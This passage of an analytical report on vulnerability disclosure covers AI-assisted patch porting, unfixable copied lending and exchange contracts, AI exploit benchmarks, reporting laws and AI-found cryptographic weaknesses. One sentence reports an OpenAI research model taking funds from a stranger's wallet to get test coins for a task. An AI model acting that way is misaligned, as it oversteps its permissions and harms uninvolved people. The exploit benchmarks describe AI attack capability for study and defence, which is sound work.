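| New names or other small edits | 49.4% |
| A different structure | 24.0% |

The edits that hide a missing fix from a text search also make the fix harder to carry over. In one case, a Linux fix passed a setting inside a data structure that did not exist in GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for security. Carrying the fix over required passing the setting through a chain of four functions instead, which PortGPT failed to do.

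Yang and colleagues counted a success when the result agreed with the fix that human developers had written, which doesn't show that it stops an attack. They ran real tests on 45 cases, and PortGPT passed 80% of them. A current model would very likely do better. *BackportBench* (2025) also found that AI agents beat older porting tools, though the results varied with the programming language. *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting* (2026) addresses differences between two codebases that a developer can't see from the patch alone. Developers at the researchers' partner company considered handling these differences the most burdensome part of the work.

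PortGPT took an average of 2.2 minutes per case and cost $0.38. Even with a full day of human checks, that would be a tiny part of the 200 days or more that many Bitcoin copies took to be repaired. Most of that delay must come from noticing the fix, deciding that it matters and preparing a release. A finder can shorten the first two steps by sending each copy's developers a tested patch, adapted to their code, along with the warning. This raises a in the rule above, the chance that the developers act in time. AI also raises p, the chance of an attack on a copy whose developers aren't warned. If p rose from 20% to 80% in the Bitcoin Private example, the warning would have been worth sending at a leak risk of up to 7.7%.

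Even a tested patch won't help every copy. Some contracts copied from lending and exchange projects can't be patched. An abandoned coin has no developers to warn, so it may be most useful to warn the exchanges that list it, which can stop trading before an attacker sells counterfeit coins.

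## Copied lending and exchange contracts: flaws that cannot be repaired in place

A coin copied from Bitcoin may get a fix years late, but the developers of a smart contract often can't fix it at all, because its code normally can't change once it is on a blockchain. Some developers leave themselves a way to switch users to new code. Others give up that power, because anyone who can replace the code can also take the contract's money.

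Operators of an unchangeable contract have four other ways to protect the money, though they have to build some of them in before launch.

| Response | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops trading, borrowing or every function | Whoever holds the switch can freeze honest users' money |
| Cap | Limits how much the contract accepts, lends or pays out | Honest users run into the limit too |
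| Drain to safety | Moves the money out before an attacker does | The rescuer often has to use the flaw |
| Migrate | Opens a corrected contract and asks users to move | Some users never move |

### Compound's copies and the empty market

Compound is a lending service with a separate market for each coin. People who deposit coins receive shares in that market and can borrow other coins against them. The contract values the shares with a simple division:

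```
value of one share = coins in the market / number of shares
```

Rounding in someone's favour by one share gives away half the market when there are only two shares, compared with a millionth when there are a million. A newly opened market has few shares or none, so one person can own nearly all of them and raise their value by sending the market extra coins. The contract may then lend that person far more than the shares are really worth.

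This weakness had been in the code since Compound launched its second version, V2, according to *Hundred Finance Hacked for $6.8 Million* (2023). It matters only if a market has few shares and people can already borrow against them. Compound could therefore run the flawed code safely by opening each market with borrowing switched off, adding a deposit that nobody would withdraw, and only then allowing borrowing. Unchained cites a count of 128 copies of V2 in May 2024, whose developers did not necessarily know this procedure.

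| | Hundred Finance | Onyx | Sonne Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of theft | 15 April 2023 | 1 November 2023 | May 2024 |
| Loss | $6.8–7.4 million | $2.1 million | About $20 million |
| What its developers missed | They left an unused, empty market open | They did not fix a flaw that an audit had identified | They opened a market in separate steps that anyone could trigger |

Hundred had two contracts for the same form of bitcoin. Customers used one and the other was empty, as Behnke explains in an account for Halborn. Hundred announced the theft 25 minutes after it happened and published a full explanation eight days later. In between, it publicly asked the developers of other Compound V2 copies to get in touch, because this was "a general flaw in the code" (CryptoNewz's *Hundred Finance Suffers $7 Million Loss in Optimism Hack*). The appeal probably gave attackers little help, since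 anyone could already study the theft on the blockchain, but it reached only the developers who saw it and answered.

Onyx lost its money 200 days after the theft from Hundred. A security specialist told DL News that the main steps of the two attacks were the same. CertiK's *Post Mortem* dates the audit report that identified the flaw to 27 February 2023, so Onyx had a warning 47 days before the theft from Hundred and still had not acted on it in November.

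ForkLog reports that two copies had already lost money this way, and Compound experts had publicly described the weakness, before Sonne opened a market for a coin called VELO. Sonne's users approved the new market by vote, and a time lock then delayed the change by one or two days (reports differ). Projects use such delays to let users examine a change and leave if they dislike it, but this one also gave the attacker time to prepare. According to Halborn, Sonne had split the opening into several transactions that anyone could execute once the delay ended. The attacker executed them first and so controlled how the market opened.

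A volunteer from the Security Alliance (SEAL), a non-profit that helps cryptocurrency projects in emergencies, saved another $6.5 million by depositing some VELO in the empty market during the theft. A deposit beforehand would have cost Sonne very little.

Luke Youngblood, a security engineer, concluded that "you should not fork code that you don't understand". That is sound advice, but the usual ways of learning about a flaw would not have warned these projects either. Compound had no urgent need to repair its own contracts, so a developer who watched the original for fixes might have found none to copy. The developers of the copies needed an instruction, and nobody was responsible for sending it. The problem also affected lenders that had not copied Compound. Gingu and Xie list Radiant Capital and Wise Finance among those that attackers hit through empty markets.

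### Balancer: paused pools, frozen accounts and a stopped blockchain

Balancer is an exchange where people trade against pools of coins that other users have deposited. On 3 November 2025 a thief used a rounding error in its second version, V2, to take more than $100 million.

In October 2021 a Trail of Bits audit had reported the same flaw to Balancer in a related kind of pool, but marked it "undetermined severity" because the auditors couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it. In September 2022 they reviewed the pools that the thief later attacked, but the faulty mathematical library was outside the agreed scope (Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025)). Balancer had the finding four years before the attack, but its severity was never settled in triage.

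The times below come mainly from Rekt's *Balancer*.

| When (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 November, 07:46 | The monitoring company Hypernative detects abnormal trades |
| About 08:07 | Balancer has paused all the newer pools it can |
| 08:39 | First copycat attack |
| About 09:45 | Operators of the Berachain network stop their whole blockchain |
| After 15:45 | Balancer's official account confirms the theft |
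| 4 November | Berachain distributes software for an emergency hard fork |
| About 12 November | Balancer and the security company Certora finish rescuing money from other pools at risk |

Pausing took about 20 minutes and protected the newer pools. Balancer could not pause many older ones because its power to do so had expired. With such a time limit, depositors know that nobody can freeze their money forever. But the limit relies on the assumption that a pool is safe once it has run for years without trouble, and the theft showed that this assumption was wrong.

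Balancer had already planned to retire the older design. Under a governance proposal, *BIP-585*, it would block the creation of new pools of this type from around mid-2024, but existing pools kept working and kept their deposits. Joao's *Balancer V3* (2025) reports that after the theft, Balancer made its third version the only one open to new deposits. The company behind Balancer announced in March 2026 that it was closing, though the exchange would continue (The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026)).

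Bankless reports that 27 copies of Balancer V2 existed and that most held little money. The three with the largest reported losses fared very differently:

| Copy | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BEX, on Berachain | Network operators stopped the blockchain | About $12.8 million taken, then returned |
| Beets, on Sonic | Sonic's developers froze the thief's account | $3–3.4 million taken, and the thief evaded the freeze |
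| Beethoven, on Optimism | None reported | $283,000–$1.3 million taken |

Berachain got its money back after negotiating with the operator of an automated trading bot. crypto.news says this person was behind the exploit, while Rekt counts the episode as a rescue by a friendly hacker. Both descriptions may be partly true, because someone who took the money to keep it would have a strong reason to call it a rescue once the whole blockchain had been stopped.

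Sonic's developers set the thief's balance of Sonic's own coin to zero, so the thief could not pay transaction fees. But holders of the stolen token could authorise a transfer with a signature alone and let another account pay the fee. The thief did this and sold the tokens. Merhej, Lei and Gingu (2026) explain the workaround in *The Notorious Bug Digest #6* and recommend building a freeze into the token's own contract.

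Rekt's account mentions no private warning to operators of the copies before the attack, and there was hardly time for one. The theft alerted them to the flaw, but it also showed others how to exploit it, because anyone could read the thief's program on the blockchain and change the target. Copycats began within 53 minutes and were still finding victims a week later. By then every operator had been able to read about the flaw for days, so the later losses came from operators who could not or did not respond.

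### What AI can take in a simulation

To measure how well models exploit smart contracts, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. In each test, a model worked on a private copy of the blockchain as it stood before the attack. It had an hour to find the flaw and write a program that increased its own balance by at least 0.1 of the network's coin. Models got eight attempts in the main tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with contracts attacked in 2026.

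| Test | Contracts | Exploited | Simulated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past attacks, ten models together | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| Attacks later than the models' training data, three models together | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |
| Recent contracts with no known flaw, two models | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |
| Attacks from 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 12 | $35 million |

Nobody lost money in these tests. The dollar totals depend as much on the contracts as on the models. Two contracts supplied 92% of the $4.6 million, so success rates measure the models' skill more reliably. Cheng and colleagues estimate that simulated gains have doubled every 0.7 months for recent Anthropic models, but that trend can't continue on this test because Mythos Preview already exploits all 12 contracts.

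The first, second and fourth tests used contracts that researchers already knew were vulnerable. The third test is closer to what a thief would face. GPT-5 examined all 2,849 contracts once for $3,476, or $1.22 each, and the simulated profit was only $218 before labor costs. At a tenth of the computing cost, the same two finds would have made a profit of more than $3,300. The experiment used models from 2025, so the cost and the number of finds are probably out of date.

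In the simulation, GPT-5 took $1.12 million from the FPC contract and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Opus took more because it also attacked other pools and tokens with the same weakness. Small projects lose much of the protection that obscurity gave them when a model searches for copies of flawed code without being specifically told to.

EVMbench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, has separate tests for finding, repairing and exploiting flaws. It draws on 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, most of them public contests. In the exploit test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier (OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026)). Models did worse at finding and repairing flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes the original conclusion that finding flaws is the main bottleneck. Once a flaw is published, anyone who wants to attack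 a copy of the contract no longer has to find it.

OpenZeppelin (2026), a contract auditing company, examined part of the dataset and found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit. It also warned that models may have seen the audit reports during training. OpenZeppelin sells competing expertise, but it gave technical reasons for rejecting each of the four. Four bad cases out of about 120 would not explain a jump from 33% to 71%. Memorised reports might explain more of it, so Mythos Preview's result on attacks from 2026 is better evidence of skill.

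Projects could now use the same skill defensively by asking a current model to try to exploit old findings of "undetermined severity", like Balancer's. This would be much cheaper than a new audit.

There is much less evidence of real thefts by AI. In June 2026 an OpenAI research model needed test coins for a task, could not find any, and took funds from a stranger's wallet that had an easily guessed recovery phrase (Schenck (2026), *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets*). The theft was minor and did not involve a flaw in a contract. Criminals have no reason to say whether they used a model, so the number of contract thefts that involved AI is unknown.

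### Why a warning can empty a contract

Xiao and colleagues tried to report both of the new flaws they found. The sums involved were tiny, but private reporting failed in both cases. The developers of the first contract did not answer, and while the researchers were arranging a rescue with SEAL, an anonymous hacker recovered the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the second contract. Four days after the model found the flaw in it, an attacker found the same flaw and took about $1,000.

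The remaining choice was to tell the public, which would have started a race between depositors and attackers. Suppose that depositors withdraw a constant share w of the remaining money each day, and that m is the daily rate at which someone becomes ready to attack. Each dollar either leaves first or is stolen first. The share that the attacker can expect to get is

```
m / (m + w)
```

If half of the remaining money leaves each day, w is about 0.69.

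| Average time until someone can attack | Share of the money lost |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 13% |
| 1 day | 59% |
| 2.4 hours | 94% |

A public warning saved most of the money when attackers needed ten days, but the same warning would let them take nearly all of it if a model needs only a few hours. The actual outcome depends heavily on who the depositors are. Many small holders don't watch the news, but Bankless reports that one large holder who had been inactive for three years withdrew $6.5 million within half an hour of the Balancer theft becoming public.

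Keeping a flaw secret is useful only while someone is preparing a pause, a rescue or a migration. An embargo normally ends when a fix is ready, and these contracts may never get one. Balancer and Certora kept quiet for a rescue in November 2025, when they found other old pools that were at risk but had not yet been attacked. They moved $4.1 million to safety. The block numbers in Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, suggest that this happened about nine days after the theft. Copycats were active all week, so a public warning about those pools would probably have led to large losses for their depositors.

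Another option is to warn the largest depositors first, which can protect most of the money in a pool with a few messages. The organisation behind the trading service CoW received an early alert about a previous Balancer flaw and withdrew its money without loss (*Balancer vulnerability report and actions taken*). But this approach is hard to call fair, because small depositors stay exposed without knowing it. Everyone, including potential attackers, can also see on the blockchain when several large holders suddenly withdraw.

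A sudden pause, like the closing of Zcash's Orchard pool, shows attackers which code to examine, and they can then look for copies that are still running. Contracts are usually short, and at GPT-5's average cost of $1.22, following up such a hint costs almost nothing. Operators who pause the original may therefore protect their own users but endanger people using the copies.

### Rescuers and safe harbours

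Friendly hackers sometimes use a flaw to take the money before a thief can, intending to return it. This may be the only effective response when a contract has no pause switch. It is also legally risky, because outsiders can't tell a rescue from a theft until the money is returned.

SEAL wrote its Safe Harbor Agreement to reduce that risk. A project that adopts it gives rescuers advance permission to step in during an attack (samczsun, dickson and Alexu, in *[EP 6.19] [Executable] Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement*). Balancer had adopted the agreement before November 2025. Under its terms, rescuers would receive 10% of the money they recovered, up to $1 million per rescue. They had to return everything first, give their full legal names and pass identity and sanctions checks.

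| Who recovered the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Outside rescuers | $3.9 million |
| Balancer and Certora | $4.1 million |
| StakeWise, the issuer of two of the stolen tokens | About $19.7 million |
| Berachain | About $12.8 million |

These recoveries come to about $40 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total at roughly $45 million, out of more than $125 million lost. Outside rescuers recovered less than a tenth of the $40 million. StakeWise recovered five times as much as they did because it had kept emergency control over its own tokens. Berachain recovered funds because its operators could stop the network. Many cryptocurrency users want to avoid such centralised powers, but here they protected far more money than the safe harbour did.

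The agreement still seems worth having, since it cost Balancer about $380,000 in rewards for the $3.8 million that identified rescuers returned. Its main weakness is that it covers only attacks in progress, so it doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw with AI and wants to move the money before any attack. Certora could act early because it already worked for Balancer. Nobody has given rescuers permission to move money out of an anonymous developer's contract, or out of a copy that never adopted the agreement. Even if a project promises not to sue, a rescuer could still be prosecuted.

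In the discussion of the proposal, one Balancer user asked how future rescuers would interpret identity checks. Another pointed out that a person who takes money back from criminals is in danger if their name leaks. Rescuers on the Arbitrum network, who had recovered only about $49,000 in total, gave up their rewards by not identifying themselves. Without identity checks, however, a project might pay a reward to the thief or to someone under sanctions.

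The incentives also seem to favor theft over rescue. Balancer offered the thief $25.6 million, 20% of the stolen money, for returning the rest, crypto.news reports. A rescuer could earn at most $1 million. A project has few other options after a theft, but anyone who expects such an offer has a reason to steal first. Raising the rescuer's cap would narrow the gap but take more of users' money.

Returning the money caused another argument. Balancer planned to make depositors claim their money within 180 days and give up any legal claims over the theft. After that, the community could decide what to do with any unclaimed money. One user asked why Balancer didn't just send the coins back to their owners. That would have been fairer to people who don't follow the forum, but some owners had deposited through other services, which made them harder to identify.

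### Warning every copy at once

A list of the other copies, drawn up before the attack, would have been more useful than Hundred's appeal for them to get in touch. It would need to give a contact for each copy, the blockchains it runs on, and whether anyone can pause it. SEAL or another coordinator could then ask all the teams to pause at the same moment without explaining why. This would avoid sending details of the flaw to 27 teams, some of them anonymous, but each team would have to trust the coordinator enough to stop its business.

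A copy could also pause automatically whenever the original does. The first known copycat attack came about half an hour after Balancer's pauses, which is plenty of time for a program to respond but very little for a group of people in different time zones. Automatic pausing would not have helped copies that the original thief had already reached. A false alarm at the original would also stop every copy that pauses with it, and borrowers who can't add collateral during a pause may lose what they have pledged. The case for automatic pausing is stronger for an exchange, where a pause can still let depositors withdraw their share.

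Loan caps limit losses from an attack without anyone having to react. If Sonne had limited total loans against the new VELO market to $100,000 for its first month, the attacker could have borrowed no more than that against it. Few honest customers would have noticed the limit, because a new market has few customers.

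## Telling governments first: reporting laws and the cryptographic findings of December 2026

OpenAI and its partners voluntarily told several governments about the PHP flaws before the release. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software in the European Union have had to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is attacking a flaw in their product. China has required reports since 2021, even for flaws that no one is known to be attacking.

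### What the European and Chinese rules require

Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of hardware and software, requires manufacturers, including software companies, to report an "actively exploited vulnerability" once they become aware of it. The term means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in someone's system without permission. Finding a flaw or receiving a report of one does not by itself trigger the duty.

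The early warning, due within 24 hours, may contain little more than the product's name and the countries where it is available. Within 72 hours of learning of the attack, the manufacturer must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any steps users can take. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The manufacturer files all three reports on one platform, which delivers them to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team. That team normally informs its counterparts in other countries, but it may delay doing so on security grounds. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

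Under the Act, volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose have no duty to report. The rules are lighter for "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that give long-term support to projects businesses rely on. Stewards must report exploited flaws only to the extent that they take part in developing the software, and they can't be fined. A company that puts the same code into a product it sells has the full reporting duty.

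China's rule covers far more flaws:

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 11 September 2026 | 1 September 2021 |
| Who must report | Manufacturers, and stewards in part | Suppliers of network products |
| Trigger | Evidence of an attack | Knowledge of the flaw |
| First report due | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Recipient | A national response team and ENISA | The industry ministry |

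China encourages independent finders to report flaws to the ministry but does not require it. It does forbid them to give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's supplier. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after the company failed to tell it promptly about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common logging library. One of the company's engineers had reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the library.

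The European rule would have changed little in the PHP case. Nobody had to report the flaw in August, when only researchers were known to have an exploit. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit it on 17 October, but that might not have required a report either, because an attempt doesn't show that anyone got in. By the time successful attacks were reported, the fix was public. The duty matters most when a company discovers that attackers are already using a flaw it has not fixed.

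### The danger of a government store

If a government collects unrepaired flaws, thieves may try to steal the collection, and its own spies may be tempted to use it. More than 50 security experts raised both objections in an open letter in October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. An earlier case at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had already shown the danger. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for its own use and built an exploit called EternalBlue. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017, and the WannaCry malware used it to spread the following month.

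Supporters of reporting reply that governments can't protect hospitals or power companies from attacks they haven't heard about. This is a good argument for the European rule, because at least one attacker already has the flaw and an early warning can omit the technical details. It is a weaker argument for China's rule. If a government had received all the AI-found flaws in Patrick Garrity's count before anyone fixed them, 14 would have required an urgent warning and 1,047 would have been useful mainly to someone planning an attack.

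### An unnamed weakness

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed to the US government discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14412 in June to hasten the same move.

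Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the centre had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

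On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as finders. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and the exact dates, and did not mention any legal duty to report. They also did not say whether they had both found the same weakness. If they did, a third laboratory is much more likely to find it too.

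The usual dates look odd in this case:

| Date | The cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Found | "In recent months" |
| Reported | Secret, but possibly by October |
| Fix written, visible and released | Replacement standards since August 2024 |
| Fix installed | First half of 2027 at Anthropic and OpenAI, years later elsewhere |
| First attack | None known |

The October estimate comes from *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic had paused its AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and one dated the pause to October. If the request came after Anthropic reported its findings, the government knew about them for at least a month before it warned the public.

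### Why nobody can patch an algorithm

A flaw in PHP is a mistake in one program, and PHP's developers can correct it. A weakness in an encryption algorithm affects every program that uses the algorithm, even if its programmers made no mistakes, so no single maintainer can be notified. The US standards institute NIST can withdraw its approval of an algorithm, but it can't update the browsers, bank cards and servers that use it.

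The fix is to switch to a different algorithm. Both ends of a connection must support the new algorithm before either can drop the old one, and some devices can't be updated at all. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) therefore calls agility, the ability to change algorithms easily, the real measure of readiness.

Switching algorithms also doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. An embargo on a software flaw can end safely once everyone has installed the fix, but publishing a way to break an encryption algorithm could expose years of old messages.

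Progress varies widely. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, but Britain kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. Digital signatures, which prove who sent something, also need a replacement of their own, and cryptocurrencies depend on them.

The replacement also has to be sound. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on possible theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. Many people confused these papers with the secret findings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, distinguishes the two and notes that the NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM, one of the algorithms in the papers. The papers are a reason to keep the ability to switch algorithms again, but not to delay the first switch.

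In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication helped other researchers without putting anyone at risk. The December findings, however, concerned cryptography that people already relied on.

### How much the warning gave away

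Within a day, outsiders had a good idea of where to look for the weakness. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, compared the methods on the list. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Many current signatures rely on elliptic curves. He thought RSA, an older method, might still be adequate for a while.

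The list alone is weak evidence, because the NSA had stopped approving the best-known of these curves, P-256, for its most sensitive systems years earlier. But Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word more loosely than most people do. Christopher Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) collects these hints and points out that some may not be based on inside knowledge.

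This kind of hint is less useful than the one that led Chainguard to the PHP flaw. A model searching PHP can read all the code and test a suspected flaw by running it, whereas someone who knows only that a curve has a weakness still has to solve a research problem that mathematicians have studied for decades. But a rival laboratory that knows a current model can find the solution might spend far more on the search.

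### Changing Bitcoin's signatures

Bitcoin owners authorise payments by signing them with a private key, and every node checks the signature against the matching public key. Anyone who could calculate the private key from the public one could spend the coins, because the network would accept their signature as valid. Bitcoin uses a 256-bit elliptic curve other than P-256, so it would be affected by a better attack on all curves of that size but not by a weakness specific to P-256.

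Many Bitcoin addresses hide the public key until the owner first spends from them, but the public keys for many of the earliest coins are already visible, which leaves those coins more exposed. CoinDesk reported that, hours after the NSA's warning, four wallets inactive since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer kinds of address. This is a sensible precaution, but it hides the key only until the owner spends from the new address.

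A lasting repair needs a new kind of signature. Developers could add one with a soft fork, but miners and other users would have to agree on the design, and each owner would then have to move their coins. If 50 million holdings needed one payment each and the network handled 500,000 payments a day, the move would take 100 days using the network's full capacity, or 400 days using a quarter of it. The time needed to reach agreement would be extra.

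The hardest decision is what to do about coins that nobody moves. If the network keeps accepting old signatures, a thief may take those coins, but if it stops, it freezes the money of people who lost their keys and people who didn't hear the news. Zcash's engineers faced an easier decision when they closed Orchard, because they could reopen it a day later. They could also prepare the closure quietly with a few miners, whereas Bitcoin's users would have to argue about a new signature in public.

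Analysts disagreed about whether Bitcoin could change in time. Standard Chartered warned that its decentralised governance could slow the upgrade, and halved its 2027 price forecast to $100,000. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Gautam Chhugani of the research firm Bernstein was more optimistic because of the skill of Bitcoin's cryptographers and some recent proposals. The exchange Coinbase noted that Anthropic's published papers did not affect the hash-based signatures under consideration for future upgrades. *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning, and Who Is Upgrading* (Stone, 2026) reports that Solana and Zcash were speeding up their own changes.

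### The market's response

Bitcoin fell about 13% on 3 December and traded as low as $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares attributed much of that day's selling to fears about cryptography. Early on 5 December the price dropped below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November (Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026)).

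The warning does not explain the whole month's fall. These figures imply a price of about $82,000 on 4 November and near $58,500 just before the drop on 3 December, so more than half of the decline seems to have come before that drop. Rumours that AI had broken RSA were circulating by then, and Bitcoin had been falling for months.

By 7 December, Bitcoin's price was around $46,500. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, thought the companies' statement had done little to help. That may be too harsh, since the price was at least 13% above Saturday's low, though the statement may not have caused the recovery. With Zcash, investors stayed calm until they learned that nobody could rule out counterfeiting. This time, officials had left open from the start which algorithms were affected, so investors had to consider that Bitcoin's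 might be one of them.

### Was the warning worth the hint?

A warning helps if it shortens the replacement of the old algorithm by more than it speeds up hostile finders. Let T be the time that replacement takes without a warning and T′ the time with one. Let r and r′ be the rates at which a hostile finder discovers the weakness without and with the hint. By the earlier formula for rediscovery, the warning lowers the risk if

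```
r′ × T′ < r × T, which means r′ / r < T / T′
```

The times below are assumptions, apart from the seven months that Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed themselves.

| Who is replacing the algorithm | Without a warning | With a warning | Largest harmless increase in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or OpenAI | 36 months | 7 months | About five times |
| A cryptocurrency that acts twice as fast | 60 months | 30 months | Two times |
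| An operator that ignores the warning | 48 months | 48 months | None |

The warning was probably worthwhile for large companies. It is harder to justify for a cryptocurrency whose users can't agree, because they bear the same added risk for less benefit. But keeping quiet would not have protected them for long. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the discovery dates from October and the lag applies to this kind of work, a rival could make the same discovery in January.

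Naming the algorithm now would probably do more good than harm, provided the methods stay secret. Rivals already have Valsorda's analysis, while operators still don't know which systems to replace first. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that break important systems. If the outside guesses are wrong, naming the algorithm would also stop people from working on the wrong problem. The case for silence is stronger if the weakness affects something outsiders don't suspect.

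### A first look for the NSA

Reuters' sources said the NSA is considering rules that would let it see every significant AI-assisted codebreaking result early. People in the AI industry might need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and companies might have to limit what their customers can do. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding. Google had also paused its research at the agency's request.

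Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian objected that foreign companies would carry on, because nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their statement, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act. Clearances could also exclude many of the people best able to help. One source said some cryptographers from outside the United States might lose access to their own work.

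The NSA has a conflict of interest, since a weakness that endangers American systems may also let it read foreign messages. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. In December the agency told operators to replace the vulnerable algorithms, which also makes the weaknesses less useful for spying. But a permanent right to see findings first would let it choose not to warn operators next time, without anyone outside knowing.

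A deadline would reduce that danger. The NSA could have 30 days, for example, to assess a finding before the company briefed NIST and the main organisations that have to replace the algorithm. Those organisations would still have to keep the method secret, perhaps for years, but the NSA would no longer be the only one deciding whether to warn them.
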